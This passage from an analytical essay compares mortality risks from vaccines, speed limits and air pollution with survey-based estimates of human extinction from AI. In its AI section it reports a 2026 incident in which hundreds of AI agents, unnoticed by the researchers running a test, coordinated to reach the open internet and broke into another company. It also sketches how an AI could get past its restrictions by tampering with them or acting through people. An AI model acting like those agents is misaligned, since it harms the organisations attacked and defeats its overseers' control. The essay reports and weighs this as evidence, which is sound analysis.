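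Rotavirus killed only a few dozen children a year in the United States, but between 352,000 and 592,000 worldwide, mostly in poor countries. With about 130 million births a year, that is between 1 in 220 and 1 in 370 children. A vaccine that prevented 70% of these deaths would have saved at least 19 children for every 10,000 vaccinated and caused one case of intussusception. Doctors can usually treat the condition with an enema or surgery, though many families in poor countries live far from a hospital. Even if every case had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved at least 19 children for each one it killed. Rotavirus vaccines tend to work less well in poor countries, but at 40% efficacy the vaccine would still have saved about 11 children for each one it killed.

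Some ethicists and scientists therefore argued that poor countries should use RotaShield despite its withdrawal. Many health officials in those countries replied that they could hardly give their children a vaccine that Americans considered too dangerous for their own. They had reason to fear that parents would refuse it, and perhaps other vaccines as well. As an argument about safety, though, the reply is weak. Judging the vaccine by a single standard, whether it makes the child who receives it safer, can lead to different decisions in Ohio and Malawi. (It isn't even clear that American infants were better off without RotaShield, since rotavirus put tens of thousands of them in hospital every year.)

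No replacement reached the market until the mid-2000s, partly because regulators now wanted very large trials. The replacements have been safer. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants in five countries and no increase in sub-Saharan Africa. Children who died of rotavirus during the wait were also harmed by a decision about risk, but no register recorded their deaths that way.

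### The AstraZeneca vaccine and age limits

In early 2021 doctors noticed that a few people given AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine developed blood clots, often in the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that make blood clot. By 31 March the British medicines regulator had received reports of 79 cases, 19 of them fatal, after about 20 million doses. That came to about four cases and one death per million doses.

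The risk from COVID-19 rises steeply with age, but the clotting disorder seemed somewhat more common in younger people. The Winton Centre, a group at Cambridge University that studies how to communicate risk, compared the two risks for 100,000 people in each age group when few people were infected. Over 16 weeks, vaccinating people in their sixties would prevent about 14 admissions to intensive care and cause 0.2 cases of serious clotting. For people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 cases.

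On 7 April the government's vaccine advisers recommended offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine where one was available. For older people, the benefit of the same dose far outweighed the risk. The balance for young people also depended on how much infection there was. With ten times as much, vaccinating people in their twenties would have prevented about seven admissions, and the benefit would have outweighed the risk for them too.

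A month later, on 7 May, the advisers raised the age limit to 40. In April, vaccinating people in their thirties had been estimated to prevent 2.7 admissions for every 0.8 cases of clotting it caused. But the regulator had since counted 242 cases and 49 deaths, which made the disorder look more than twice as common as it had in March. Infections had also fallen, and Britain had enough of other vaccines to offer people in their thirties an alternative without much delay. A country with no alternative and a growing epidemic could reasonably have kept using AstraZeneca for the same age group.

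### When the recipient is not the main beneficiary

People take many vaccines partly to protect others, but all these decisions are based on the risks and benefits to the person vaccinated. That basis fits the tetanus vaccine, because tetanus doesn't spread from person to person.

The problem is clearest with children, who cannot consent. Their parents can accept a small risk for them in return for protection, as in Frick's hypothetical cases. But health services also vaccinate children against flu partly to protect old people, and Kraaijeveld notes that some have defended vaccinating boys against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, on similar grounds. Frick's reasoning does not cover a child who gains almost nothing. Kraaijeveld argues against vaccinating healthy children against COVID-19, and worries more generally about policies that burden one group and benefit another.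 One reply is that when today's children are old, other people's children will protect them in turn. This works better for a permanent flu programme than for a single pandemic.

Successful vaccination also weakens each person's reason to take part. When enough people are immune, an infection can't spread widely, and even the unvaccinated are fairly safe. This herd immunity requires vaccinating about 95% of people against measles and about 80% against polio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills one in 1,000 people who catch it and a perfectly effective vaccine kills one in 10 million. Getting vaccinated is in a person's interest only if their chance of infection is above 1 in 10,000. In a well-vaccinated country, that chance may be lower. But if everyone declines for that reason, the disease comes back and kills far more people than the vaccine would have.

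The break-even test therefore gives different answers for one dose and for the whole programme. If nearly everybody would catch the disease without a programme, having one makes each person's risk about 10,000 times lower. James draws the same distinction between a single car journey and the whole pattern of traffic. A parent may still object that her child's alternative is to go unvaccinated in a country where almost everyone else is vaccinated, and that one child makes no difference to herd immunity. Kraaijeveld agrees that one person's contribution is unlikely to matter. The philosophers Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu answer that people should still contribute, out of fairness, because they benefit from protection that others have provided.

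Even if they are right, that doesn't mean governments may force people to be vaccinated. Mandates usually rest on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits a state to restrict someone's freedom only to prevent harm to others. This argument is strong for a vaccine that reliably stops transmission, but much weaker for one that mainly keeps the recipient out of hospital. Kraaijeveld concludes that people should be free to decide whether to be vaccinated against COVID-19 for the sake of others. There are also practical objections. According to Boucher's *Covid-19 inquiry latest*, Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic found that compulsory vaccination for some staff had little support among professionals in England and had probably made certain groups more hesitant about vaccines.

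### Compensation in 2026

If society asks people to take a small risk partly to protect others, it has a strong reason to look after those who are harmed. The United States has two schemes for doing this, and they treat injured people very differently.

The older one, the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, dates from the 1980s, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Congress limited the makers' liability and set up a fund to compensate injured people, according to CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2026). A small tax on each dose pays for the fund, so millions of recipients contribute a little towards large awards for a few. *Data & Statistics* (2026), published by HRSA, the government agency that runs the program, lists 30,096 petitions between 1988 and 1 August 2026. Of these, 13,310 succeeded and 13,360 failed, and the fund has paid out about $5.6 billion.

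HRSA says that about one person received compensation for every million vaccine doses distributed between 2006 and 2024, but its totals of 11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses give nearly two per million. About 60% of the awards came from settlements in which the government did not accept that the vaccine caused the injury, and excluding them lowers the rate to 0.8 per million. The awards cover injuries of all kinds, and only about 5% of the petitions since 1988 allege a death. These figures are at best a rough guide to the risk, since some injured people never file a claim.

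People seeking compensation for an injury they blame on a COVID-19 vaccine must use the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress designed for emergencies. They have to apply within a year and prove that the vaccine directly caused a serious injury. HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) lists 14,152 claims about COVID-19 vaccines and treatments filed by 1 June 2026, of which the programme had decided 7,407. It had found 109 eligible and paid 60. It rejected most of the others for reasons unrelated to the medical evidence: 2,633 were late and 2,944 lacked the required records. It rejected another 1,457, a fifth of all rejected claims, because the proof was inadequate or the injury was not covered.

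In July 2026 the health department proposed an official list of COVID-19 vaccine injuries, according to CIDRAP's *HHS seeks to add COVID-19 countermeasure injuries to federal compensation program*. Such a list would spare some claimants from having to prove individually that the vaccine caused their injury. A bill in Congress would go further and move COVID-19 vaccines to the older compensation scheme, which would give claimants five years to file and pay up to $600,000 for a death, according to mctlaw's *Congress Urged to Pass the Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act* (2026). The firm represents claimants, and one of its lawyers advised on the bill. Gleeson's *HHS launches 4 new vaccine injury research, reporting initiatives* (2026) describes further measures on reporting, research and treatment that the department announced in October.

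Britain pays a fixed £120,000 to people whom a vaccine has left at least 60% disabled, and nothing to people with lesser disabilities. More than 24,000 people have claimed for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, but only a little over 1% have received money, mostly for the AstraZeneca vaccine, according to The Week's *What is the Covid vaccine compensation scheme?*. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid inquiry, has called for payments that depend on the severity of the injury. Morning Star's *Britain must be better prepared for another pandemic, inquiry warns* reports that she also wants a maximum of at least £200,000 and an end to the 60% rule. The government published its response on 16 October 2026.

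The 60% rule is hardest to defend when applied to people who had little to gain from the vaccine themselves. A 25-year-old care worker who took the AstraZeneca vaccine in March 2021 may have taken on slightly more risk than she avoided, while doing a lot to protect the people she looked after. If a clot left her 50% disabled, she would be paid nothing under the present scheme.

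## Before-and-after studies: speed limits, time saved and road deaths

Crashes kill far fewer people than air pollution, but the deaths are much easier to count. Governments also keep changing speed limits, so researchers can compare the same roads before and after a change and estimate how many lives people give up for faster journeys.

### How likely people are to die on the road

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The 21% in the title is the fall in deaths per person since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9% (iRAP, *WHO new data*) because the population grew. The Global Burden of Disease study estimates a higher figure, 1.34 million deaths, for 2023 (reported in Adhiambo, *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*, 2026).

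The table also includes early estimates for the United States from the federal road safety agency NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, and provisional figures for Great Britain from the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025*.

| Place | Road deaths in 2025 | Average individual risk for the year |
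|---|---|---|
| World | 1.16 million | 1 in 7,000 |
| United States | 36,640 | 1 in 9,300 |
| Great Britain | 1,556 | 1 in 43,000 |

These are the risks from traffic as a whole, and the worldwide risk is about a seventh of the risk from polluted air. Over 80 years at the same rate, the average person worldwide would have about a 1-in-90 chance of dying in a crash, and the average Briton about 1 in 540. The risk from a single drive is far smaller. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* give 1.12 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the United States for the first half of 2026. At that rate, there is about one death for every nine million ten-mile drives, including deaths outside the car.

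### The power model

The best-known formula linking speed to deaths comes from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, who based it on Swedish roads where the limit had changed. If the average speed on a road goes from v₀ to v₁, the number of fatal crashes goes from C₀ to

C₁ = C₀ × (v₁ / v₀)⁴.

Suppose a road has 50 fatal crashes a year, and raising its limit from 100 to 110 kilometres an hour raises the average speed from 100 to 104. (Drivers rarely speed up by as much as the limit rises.) The formula predicts 50 × 1.04⁴ = 58.5 fatal crashes a year, or 17% more for a 4% increase in speed.

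Deaths rise steeply with speed because faster drivers are more likely to crash and their crashes are more likely to kill. Nilsson used a power of two for crashes that cause any injury. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian researcher, pooled many later studies and found that, for deaths, a power of about four fits rural roads and motorways, while a power nearer three fits city streets.

### What American drivers gained from higher limits

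Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save fuel. In 1987 it let states raise the limit to 65, but only on rural interstates (long-distance motorways). In *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone used this change to work out how much time drivers saved for each life lost. Average speeds rose by about 4%, or 2.5 miles an hour, and death rates rose by roughly 35%, twice the increase the power model predicts.

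Ashenfelter and Greenstone estimate that drivers in the 21 states for which they had complete data saved about 125,000 hours per life lost. At the average hourly wage, that time was worth $1.54 million in 1997 prices, give or take about a third.

The 125,000 hours that drivers saved equal about 21 years of waking life. A crash victim who would have lived another 40 years loses more than 230,000 waking hours, nearly twice what all the drivers together gained. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of the higher limit, because under the lower limit the drivers would still have been alive during those hours, though in a car.

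Congress abolished the national speed limit in 1995, and by April 2019 the maximum was at least 70 miles an hour in 41 states. Farmer (2019), in *The effects of higher speed limits on traffic fatalities*, estimated how many deaths higher limits had caused in total. He did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. He modelled each state's yearly death rate per mile driven using its maximum speed limit, unemployment, share of young drivers, seat-belt use and the decline in deaths over time. Each 5 miles an hour added to the maximum was associated with an 8.5% higher death rate on interstates and other freeways (range 5.5% to 11.5%) and a 2.8% higher rate on other roads (0.9% to 4.7%).

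Farmer concludes that higher speed limits caused 36,760 deaths between 1993 and 2017, including 1,934 in 2017. The 2017 deaths amount to an average individual risk of about 1 in 170,000 for that year, about a twentieth of the total risk from traffic.

But 23,122 of the 36,760 deaths were on the other roads, where Farmer's evidence is weaker. A state's maximum limit usually applies to its best motorways, so it can affect smaller roads only indirectly, for example if drivers get used to going fast. If the true effect were at the bottom of his range, the death toll on these other roads would be about 7,000. The finding for motorways is more secure, as *Evaluation of speed limit policy impacts on rural interstate fatalities*, which covers 2001 to 2016, also finds more fatal crashes in states with higher limits.

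### Choosing roads to compare

Road deaths also change with the weather, the economy and the safety of cars, so researchers compare the roads where the limit changed with similar roads where it stayed the same. If deaths rise by 10% where the limit went up and fall by 5% on the comparison roads, they attribute a rise of about 15 percentage points to the new limit. This works only if deaths on both sets of roads would otherwise have followed the same trend, and if the new limit has no effect on the comparison roads.

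The second condition is hard to meet. Lave and Elias, whose study Farmer discusses, argued that higher interstate limits let the police move to more dangerous roads, and that deaths per mile across all roads fell by 3% to 5% as a result. If so, the higher limits made the comparison roads safer, so a comparison with those roads overstates the deaths the limits caused. Critics replied that rural interstates have too few deaths for an increase there to show up in a total for all roads.

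Governments also don't choose roads at random. They may raise limits on roads that were already becoming safer, or lower them after an unusually bad year, when deaths would probably have fallen anyway.

Van Benthem (2015) studied speed limit increases of 10 miles an hour in the western United States in 1987 and 1996. He told Vox that he could compare rural interstates with similar rural freeways that the 1987 change did not affect. Drivers went only 3 to 4 miles an hour faster, but interstates with the new limit of 65 miles an hour had 14% more crashes and 44% more fatal crashes.

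He also found more air pollution near the faster roads (including 14% to 24% more carbon monoxide) and a 9% higher rate of fetal deaths late in pregnancy. The fetal death result is doubtful. The Regulatory Review's *Do Lower Speed Limits Cost Society Less?* points out that it depends heavily on how he set up his model, and that he found no clear effect on premature births or infant deaths, which one would expect to rise too.

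Van Benthem estimates that the higher limits cost society two to seven times as much as they were worth. Many drivers still gained by going faster, because other people bore part of the harm. Counting only fuel and the danger to himself, a driver gained from going faster if he valued a statistical life at up to $6 million. Once van Benthem included the harm to everyone else, the higher limits were worthwhile only if a statistical life was worth less than $0.9 million.

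### The 20 mph limit in Wales

Wales, by contrast, lowered its default limit on streets with street lights, most of them residential, from 30 to 20 miles an hour on 17 September 2023. *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by Senedd Research, the Welsh Parliament's research service, compares injury collisions in the year to June 2023 with those in 2024. It combines 20 and 30 mph roads because so many roads moved from one group to the other.

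| Country | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
|---|---|---|
| Wales | −22.5% | −0.2% |
| England | −4.7% | −1.3% |
| Scotland | +1.5% | −7.4% |

The policy reduced collisions on the affected Welsh roads by about 19% if they would otherwise have followed the English trend, or by 24% if they would have followed the Scottish trend.

Later figures are similar. From April to June 2026, collisions on these roads were 37% lower than in the same months of 2023, and casualties 35% lower, according to the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*. The number of people killed or injured fell from 584 to 378. But Nation.Cymru's *Casualties on Wales’ 20mph and 30mph roads fall by 35%* (2026) reports that casualties on all Welsh roads fell by 25%. This implies a fall of about 14% on roads the policy didn't cover, so the new limit probably didn't cause the whole 35% fall.

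*Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* (Browning, 2026) reports a claim by Lee Waters, the former minister who oversaw the change, that casualties had not fallen in England or on the other Welsh roads. He is wrong about both on these figures, although casualties did fall more on the Welsh roads with lower limits.

Britain's statistics regulator is more cautious. It recommends comparing three years of collisions before the change with three years after it, and notes that there are no official figures for how much traffic uses roads with each speed limit (OSR, 2026). If drivers moved from the slower streets to other roads, some of the collisions may have moved with them. The three years before the change also include the Covid lockdowns, when traffic was unusually light, so the comparison could make the policy look less effective than it was.

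Deaths across all Welsh roads rose from 84 in 2024 to 91 in 2025, an increase that opponents cite. A toll of that size varies by about ten from year to year through chance alone, and Price (2026) reports in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* that the extra deaths were on 60 and 70 mph roads. The number of people recorded as seriously injured also rose, but the Welsh Government says it can't tell how much of this comes from two police forces adopting a new way of classifying injuries.

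GoSafe, a Welsh road safety partnership, estimates that the 20mph limit adds about two minutes to a typical journey, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh drivers among UK’s safest as Cardiff tops national rankings*. Councils can restore the old limit where 20mph is too slow. Groves reports in *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits* that Anglesey council approved 22 of 25 such proposals.

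### Whether traffic is a fair exchange of risks

Contractualists who defend traffic say that drivers accept some risk from one another in return for the freedom to drive. That exchange is fair between two people who drive similar cars on the same motorway, but it can still be bad for both. If van Benthem is right and the costs and benefits fall evenly on drivers, higher limits made each driver worse off in expectation, because each gained a little from driving faster but lost more from others doing so. On the ex ante view, all of them could object to the higher limit, even though none was treated unfairly.

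The Welsh results also suggest that slower traffic protects drivers and passengers themselves. About 400 fewer of them were killed or injured on 20 and 30 mph roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, a bigger fall than for any other group, according to Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers* (2026).

People outside cars have a stronger complaint. More than half of those killed on the world's roads are walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle. Motorcyclists account for nearly a third of deaths, though they also endanger others and many gain a good deal from their speed. In Wales in 2025, cyclists were 21 times as likely as people in cars to be killed or seriously injured per kilometre travelled. Children under 16, who are too young to drive, had the highest rate of pedestrian casualties.

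Fast traffic also harms people who are not involved in crashes. It can discourage them from walking or cycling, and Elvik (2018) shows with numerical examples that the best speed limit tends to be lower when this effect is included. People who live near fast roads also breathe the exhaust. Haimerl (2021) reports that 14.9 million Germans live within two kilometres of a stretch of motorway with no speed limit.

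The trade-off between time saved and road deaths is even less equal between countries. According to WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026), low- and middle-income countries have about 60% of the world's vehicles but 92% of its road deaths.

Most people without cars still depend on roads, so they object mainly to high speeds on residential streets. The claim that traffic is a fair exchange is therefore stronger for motorways than for streets where children walk to school.

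### Accepted and justified risks

Many governments officially reject the common claim that societies accept road deaths in exchange for the benefits of driving. In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in traffic. WHO now says that all road deaths are preventable and "none are acceptable". In July 2026 UN members committed themselves to "safe systems", which are designed to allow for people's mistakes and keep speeds low enough for them to survive. The members aim to halve road deaths and serious injuries between 2021 and 2030. According to IIHS, more American states are letting local governments lower their speed limits, and federal guidance now discourages setting urban limits by how fast most drivers already go.

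None of these governments treats a road death as infinitely bad, since that would mean banning cars. Vision Zero rejects the idea that a country can settle on some number of deaths and stop trying to reduce it. But at the present pace, the world will miss the 2030 target by a wide margin.

People may accept a risk without being right to. Ashenfelter and Greenstone reason that the states that raised their limits "must have valued" the hours saved more than the lives lost. But legislators may not have known how many people would die, and Farmer notes that drivers tend to overestimate how much time they save by going fast. Voters who drive may also give too little weight to people who don't. Vox adds that the Environmental Protection Agency valued a statistical life at $7.4 million, which is several times the value of the time saved per death, even after adjusting for inflation. By that standard,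 the higher limits were a clear mistake.

Anyone who argues that people should tolerate a risk from AI because they tolerate traffic therefore has to show how much of the risk from traffic is justified. That may be much less than the world now accepts. At Great Britain's rate of road deaths, about 190,000 people would have died on the world's roads in 2025 instead of 1.16 million, and Britons still drive a lot. Poorer countries can't afford all of Britain's safer cars, safer roads and emergency care, but lower speed limits in towns cost much less.

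## Expert estimates: AI extinction risk on the same scale as the other three

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are judgements, because there are no earlier human extinctions to count. They are still worth comparing with the risks from polluted air, vaccines and traffic, provided all the figures cover the same period. On a middling estimate, AI is somewhat less likely than polluted air to kill a given person in a given year.

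### Estimating something that has never happened

The probability of an unprecedented event can sometimes be calculated. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them, who had a good theory of nuclear reactions to work from, investigated and found this very unlikely, though their report ended by recommending further work. The test went ahead, and physicists now know that ignition was impossible.

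There is no comparable theory of powerful AI. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, note that nobody should test by experiment whether AI would cause extinction unless they are already confident that it wouldn't, and that even indirect evidence usually requires building more powerful AI. That leaves theoretical models. Kovarik and colleagues consider the argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme by a powerful enough AI, would end in human extinction. To test this argument, a model would have to let the AI dismantle almost anything around it, include an outcome that represents extinction, and give the AI a realistic way past its restrictions, such as tampering with them or acting through people. Each requirement makes the model harder to analyse. They suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the danger even if it is real.

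In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that a scientific claim must be one that people can prove or disprove. That is a fair objection to presenting 10% as a measurement, but it applies equally to an estimate of zero. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, but that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate".

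### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This question set no time limit. For a version limited to the next 100 years, the mean answer was 14.4%, as cited in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

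AI Impacts collected answers for the latest round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median estimate had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles as 1% and 25% and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

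These questions combine human extinction with permanent disempowerment. If AI permanently took control but let people live, humanity would be disempowered, but the death toll might be zero. The surveys don't show how much of each answer refers to extinction, so the medians overstate the risk of extinction alone by an unknown amount.

There are also reasons to doubt that researchers hold these views firmly. In the latest survey, the median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but it was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. If different wording can move a date by 56 years, it could also change a probability estimate substantially. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the framing of the extinction question. AI Impacts replies that misunderstandings, caused partly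 by its own overly brief account of the 2022 round, have made the survey look less robust than it is.

Only about one in ten of the people contacted replied, and those who did may differ from those who didn't. Such differences can affect the results a lot. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers put a similar question to the audience, and the mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the kind of person who attends such an event. The bias in AI Impacts' survey could raise or lower its estimate. The survey's organisers think it underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less.

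### Forecasters and public figures

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked about extinction separately from other outcomes. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events) put it at 0.38%. The tournament counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction. Its figures fit the present question better than AI Impacts' do, but they date from before ChatGPT.

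The institute's newer panel answered questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

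Extinction can't be more likely than a catastrophe of this kind, because it is only the worst case of one. The probability depends heavily on how bad an event has to be to count. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 if nothing changed, but a financial loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

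Individuals' estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from under 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people define "doom" in different ways. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports an estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Because journalists choose whom to quote, quoted estimates can't be treated as a survey of experts.

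*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. The models' agreement with the human median is weak confirmation, because their training text includes people's discussions of the same surveys.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The researchers running the test hadn't known, and hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, according to a Bloomberg analysis republished in Greek by Insider.gr. The Los Angeles Times reports that 700 agents took part in the attack. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

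These incidents are good evidence for part of the argument about extinction, because they show that agents can take harmful, unauthorised actions while pursuing an ordinary task, and that a leading company can fail to notice in time. They are much weaker evidence that AI could kill everybody, since a break-in at a software company doesn't show whether an AI could get a dangerous virus made. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making such a virus depends on getting the order, temperature and surroundings right, and that a single mistake can ruin it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answers that a much cleverer system might trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

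How much an incident should change someone's estimate depends on how much more likely it was in a world heading for extinction than in a safe one. If it was twice as likely, someone who began at 5% should move to about 9.5%, and someone who began at 0.01% to about 0.02%. If AI agents would eventually have broken into something in either world, neither person should change their estimate much.

An alarming incident could also reduce the danger by making people more careful. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected early warnings to bring protective measures before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Since the Hugging Face attack, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken in favour of slowing down or said they are open to it. The panel's answers and AI Impacts' latest results predate the attack, so they don't reflect its effect in either direction.

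### One year of each practice

To compare AI with the other practices, we have to turn a probability over many years into a yearly one. If the total probability over n years is P, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

Spreading a 5% risk over 75 years, roughly the time left in this century, gives about 0.07% a year, or 1 in 1,500, which the table uses as its middle value. The 5% is the median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey and half the median from the latest one, treating every answer as if it meant extinction by 2100. The low value is the superforecasters' 0.38%, also spread over 75 years, and the high value is 10% over ten years. All three values have supporters, and some people's estimates fall well outside this range.

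Nobody has a worldwide count of fatal vaccine reactions, so the vaccination row uses American compensation records. The main fund made about 580 awards a year from 2006 to 2024, and about 5% of all its claims concern deaths. If the same share of awards is for deaths, that is about 29 deaths a year among roughly 320 million people. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, but vaccination would still be by far the smallest risk in the table.

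| Practice | Average individual risk for one year | Expected deaths a year, worldwide | Chance that nobody dies that year | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 1 in 1,000 | 7.9 million | Practically zero | Population studies |
| Traffic | 1 in 7,000 | 1.16 million | Practically zero | Crash records and estimates based on them |
| Vaccination | About 1 in 10 million | About 800 | Practically zero | Compensation claims |
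| AI extinction, low | 1 in 20,000 | 400,000 | 99.995% | Forecasters' judgement |
| AI extinction, middle | 1 in 1,500 | 5.5 million | 99.93% | Researchers' judgement |
| AI extinction, high | 1 in 95 | 84 million | 99% | Individual researchers' judgement |

The expected deaths for AI are probability-weighted averages of two outcomes, zero deaths and eight billion. Under some moral theories, such an average counts very differently from a death toll that is almost certain.

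Vaccination fits the premise, common among people who want more precaution about AI, that ordinary risks are tiny and the risk from AI is large. Even the low estimate for AI is about 500 times as high as the risk from vaccination. But traffic is about three times as dangerous as AI on the low estimate and about a fifth as dangerous on the middle one. Polluted air is more dangerous than AI on both estimates, and AI is clearly more dangerous only on the high one. With the latest survey's 10% as the middle estimate, AI would be about 1.4 times as dangerous as polluted air, a difference well within the uncertainty of either number.

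The comparison also depends on where a person lives. A Briton's yearly risk of dying on the road is about 1 in 43,000, and even the low estimate for AI is twice that. The average person's risk from polluted air exceeds the middle estimate for AI by a wider margin in India and China than elsewhere.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is convenient but may be inaccurate. If the whole 5% fell within the five years after companies first built superhuman systems, the risk would be about 1% a year, ten times that from air pollution, and then zero. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for rapid AI progress suggest a steadier risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards, though these forecasts are for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

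### One decision at a time

At the present rate, the average American has about a 1-in-125 chance of dying in traffic over 75 years. A 5% chance of extinction from AI is about six times as high. It is 450,000 times the risk of a single ten-mile drive, which is one death for every nine million trips.

Single decisions are harder to compare because nobody knows how the risk from AI divides among them. If companies release 20 leading models a year for 75 years, and each of the 1,500 releases contributes equally to a total risk of 5%, one release carries a risk of about 1 in 29,000. That is about 30 times British regulators' first estimate of the risk of death from a dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine. But it is smaller than the risk from the Keystone power station in Pennsylvania before it installed scrubbers, which was about 1 in 2,800 for an older American exposed to the average amount of its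 smoke for 20 years. If instead only ten of the 1,500 releases were dangerous, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 200, far higher than the risk from any single power station or vaccine.

AI looks much worse when we count expected deaths per decision. If one release exposes eight billion people to a 1 in 29,000 risk of death, the expected toll is about 275,000 deaths. Even the low estimate, divided in the same way, gives about 20,000. Keystone's toll was about 640 deaths a year, because its smoke put far fewer people at risk.

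A risk limit that sounds strict for a whole practice can be reckless if applied to each decision separately. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's proposal that each of us name a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept from continued AI development. Aaronson's own is 2%. If every company applied that limit separately to each new model, and the risks were independent, humanity could have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2% over 1,500 equally risky releases, the risk from each would have to stay below about 1 in 74,000.

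The risks are unlikely to be independent, however, because most releases will be safe if the methods for keeping AI under control work well, and many may be dangerous if they don't. A run of harmless releases is therefore somewhat reassuring, but less so when the next model can do things that none of the earlier ones could.

### Years of life lost

Each victim of extinction would also lose more years of life than a victim of pollution usually does. The average person alive has roughly 40 years left, and a typical crash victim loses about as many. Older Americans killed by short-term exposure to particles lost a little over four years, according to the best estimate. Multiplying the yearly risk by the years lost gives each person's expected loss from a year of each practice.

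This comes to about a day and a half for polluted air, two days for traffic, and less than four minutes for vaccination, even if everyone vaccination kills is an infant with 70 years to live. For AI, it is 18 hours on the low estimate, ten days on the middle one and five months on the high one. On the middle estimate, AI is worse than polluted air by this measure, although it causes fewer expected deaths.

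The figure for polluted air is probably too low for the world, because some victims in poorer countries are small children. If the average victim lost 20 years, each person would lose about a week of life every year to polluted air, close to the ten days for AI.

The comparison also depends heavily on age, which averages don't show. An 85-year-old woman has perhaps six years left, so she would lose little more life to extinction than an older American typically loses to a death from pollution. A ten-year-old would lose about 70 years, and one living in a rich country is very unlikely to die young from air pollution.

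## Economic models: whether the people put at risk by AI also gain

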